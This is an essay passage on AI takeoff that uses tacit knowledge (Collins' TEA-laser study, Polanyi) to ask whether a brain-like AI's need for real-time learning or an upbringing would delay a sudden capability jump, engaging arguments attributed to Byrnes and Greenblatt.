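The internet leaves out much of what skilled people know, sometimes because they don't realise they know it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser. The design had been published, but Collins found that no group built a working laser from written sources alone, and that those who succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had one. The length of a particular wire mattered, and some of the people whose lasers worked had kept it short without realising this.

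A machine that had read every paper on the subject would have had the same trouble. Many ordinary jobs are like this. A cook can hear when the pan is hot enough, and a nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the instruments show it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", called this *tacit knowledge*.

Byrnes could reply that people get such knowledge by working things out on the job, which he expects a brain-like AI to be good at. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he gives the example of running a restaurant. The developers of a language model might collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human owner has ever prepared that way; people open the restaurant and learn, and he thinks a brain-like AI would do the same. A commenter answered that people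 would probably gain from such preparation too, and would do more of it if they could learn a lesson once and use it in a thousand places.

The example also shows that the delay would come from the restaurant's schedule of one dinner service a day. An AI that started with no feel for the work would need weeks or months of services to acquire it, however fast it could think between them. Ninety copies in ninety restaurants could together work a season's worth of evenings in one night and learn that the fish runs out on Fridays. But they would still need months to learn which regulars stop coming after a price rise, because that takes months in every restaurant.

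Some unwritten skill may be less of an obstacle than it seems. A camera can record a craftsman's hands even if he can't explain what they are doing, and a good experimenter can find the right length of wire by trying several. The laser builders solved their problem by visiting one another, and a machine could ask for a visit too. Unwritten skill is a good reason to expect a brain-like AI to be worse at many jobs on its first day than its reading would suggest, but not to expect the gap to last long. Once one copy had the skill, the others could have it too.

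### What would happen to the jump

The need for an upbringing could prevent a sudden jump if human learning depends on something a machine can't get. Perhaps the algorithm works properly only in a learner with a body, a family and a child's inborn interest in other people. A laboratory that found the algorithm would then have a machine that learned little from its blocks and videos, and would need years of research into what was missing. Keller's education counts against the strictest version of this idea, since she learned with touch and a single channel for language, though she also had a body, a family and a human brain.

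An upbringing could also cause a delay. If a tenth of it had to happen in real time and in order, the developers would spend nearly two years with a machine that was first like a toddler and then like a schoolchild. They could test it at each stage, and could stop. Outsiders might notice nothing, because a few dozen chips and some teachers are easy to hide. The delay would probably be longer than a single upbringing, since the first attempt is unlikely to be the best. A team could make 26 attempts one after another in a year if each took 14 days, but five attempts at 1.8 years each would take nine years, unless the team ran several at once or restarted from a copy saved before things went wrong. That would be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's forecast of two years at most.

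Even after a slow upbringing, the number of adult brain-like AIs could jump within a month from zero to as many as the available chips could run. Greenblatt expects early versions to need far more computing power than later ones, which would limit the number of copies at first and give people more time to react.

If Byrnes is right that blocks, videos and an internet connection are enough, upbringing would have little effect on the jump. The finished AI would still be ignorant of anything it had no way to learn. When a commenter raised the delays of real experiments, Byrnes answered that he had never denied them, and that a superintelligence could run hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once. The commenter replied that people would surely notice an AI hiring that many laboratories.
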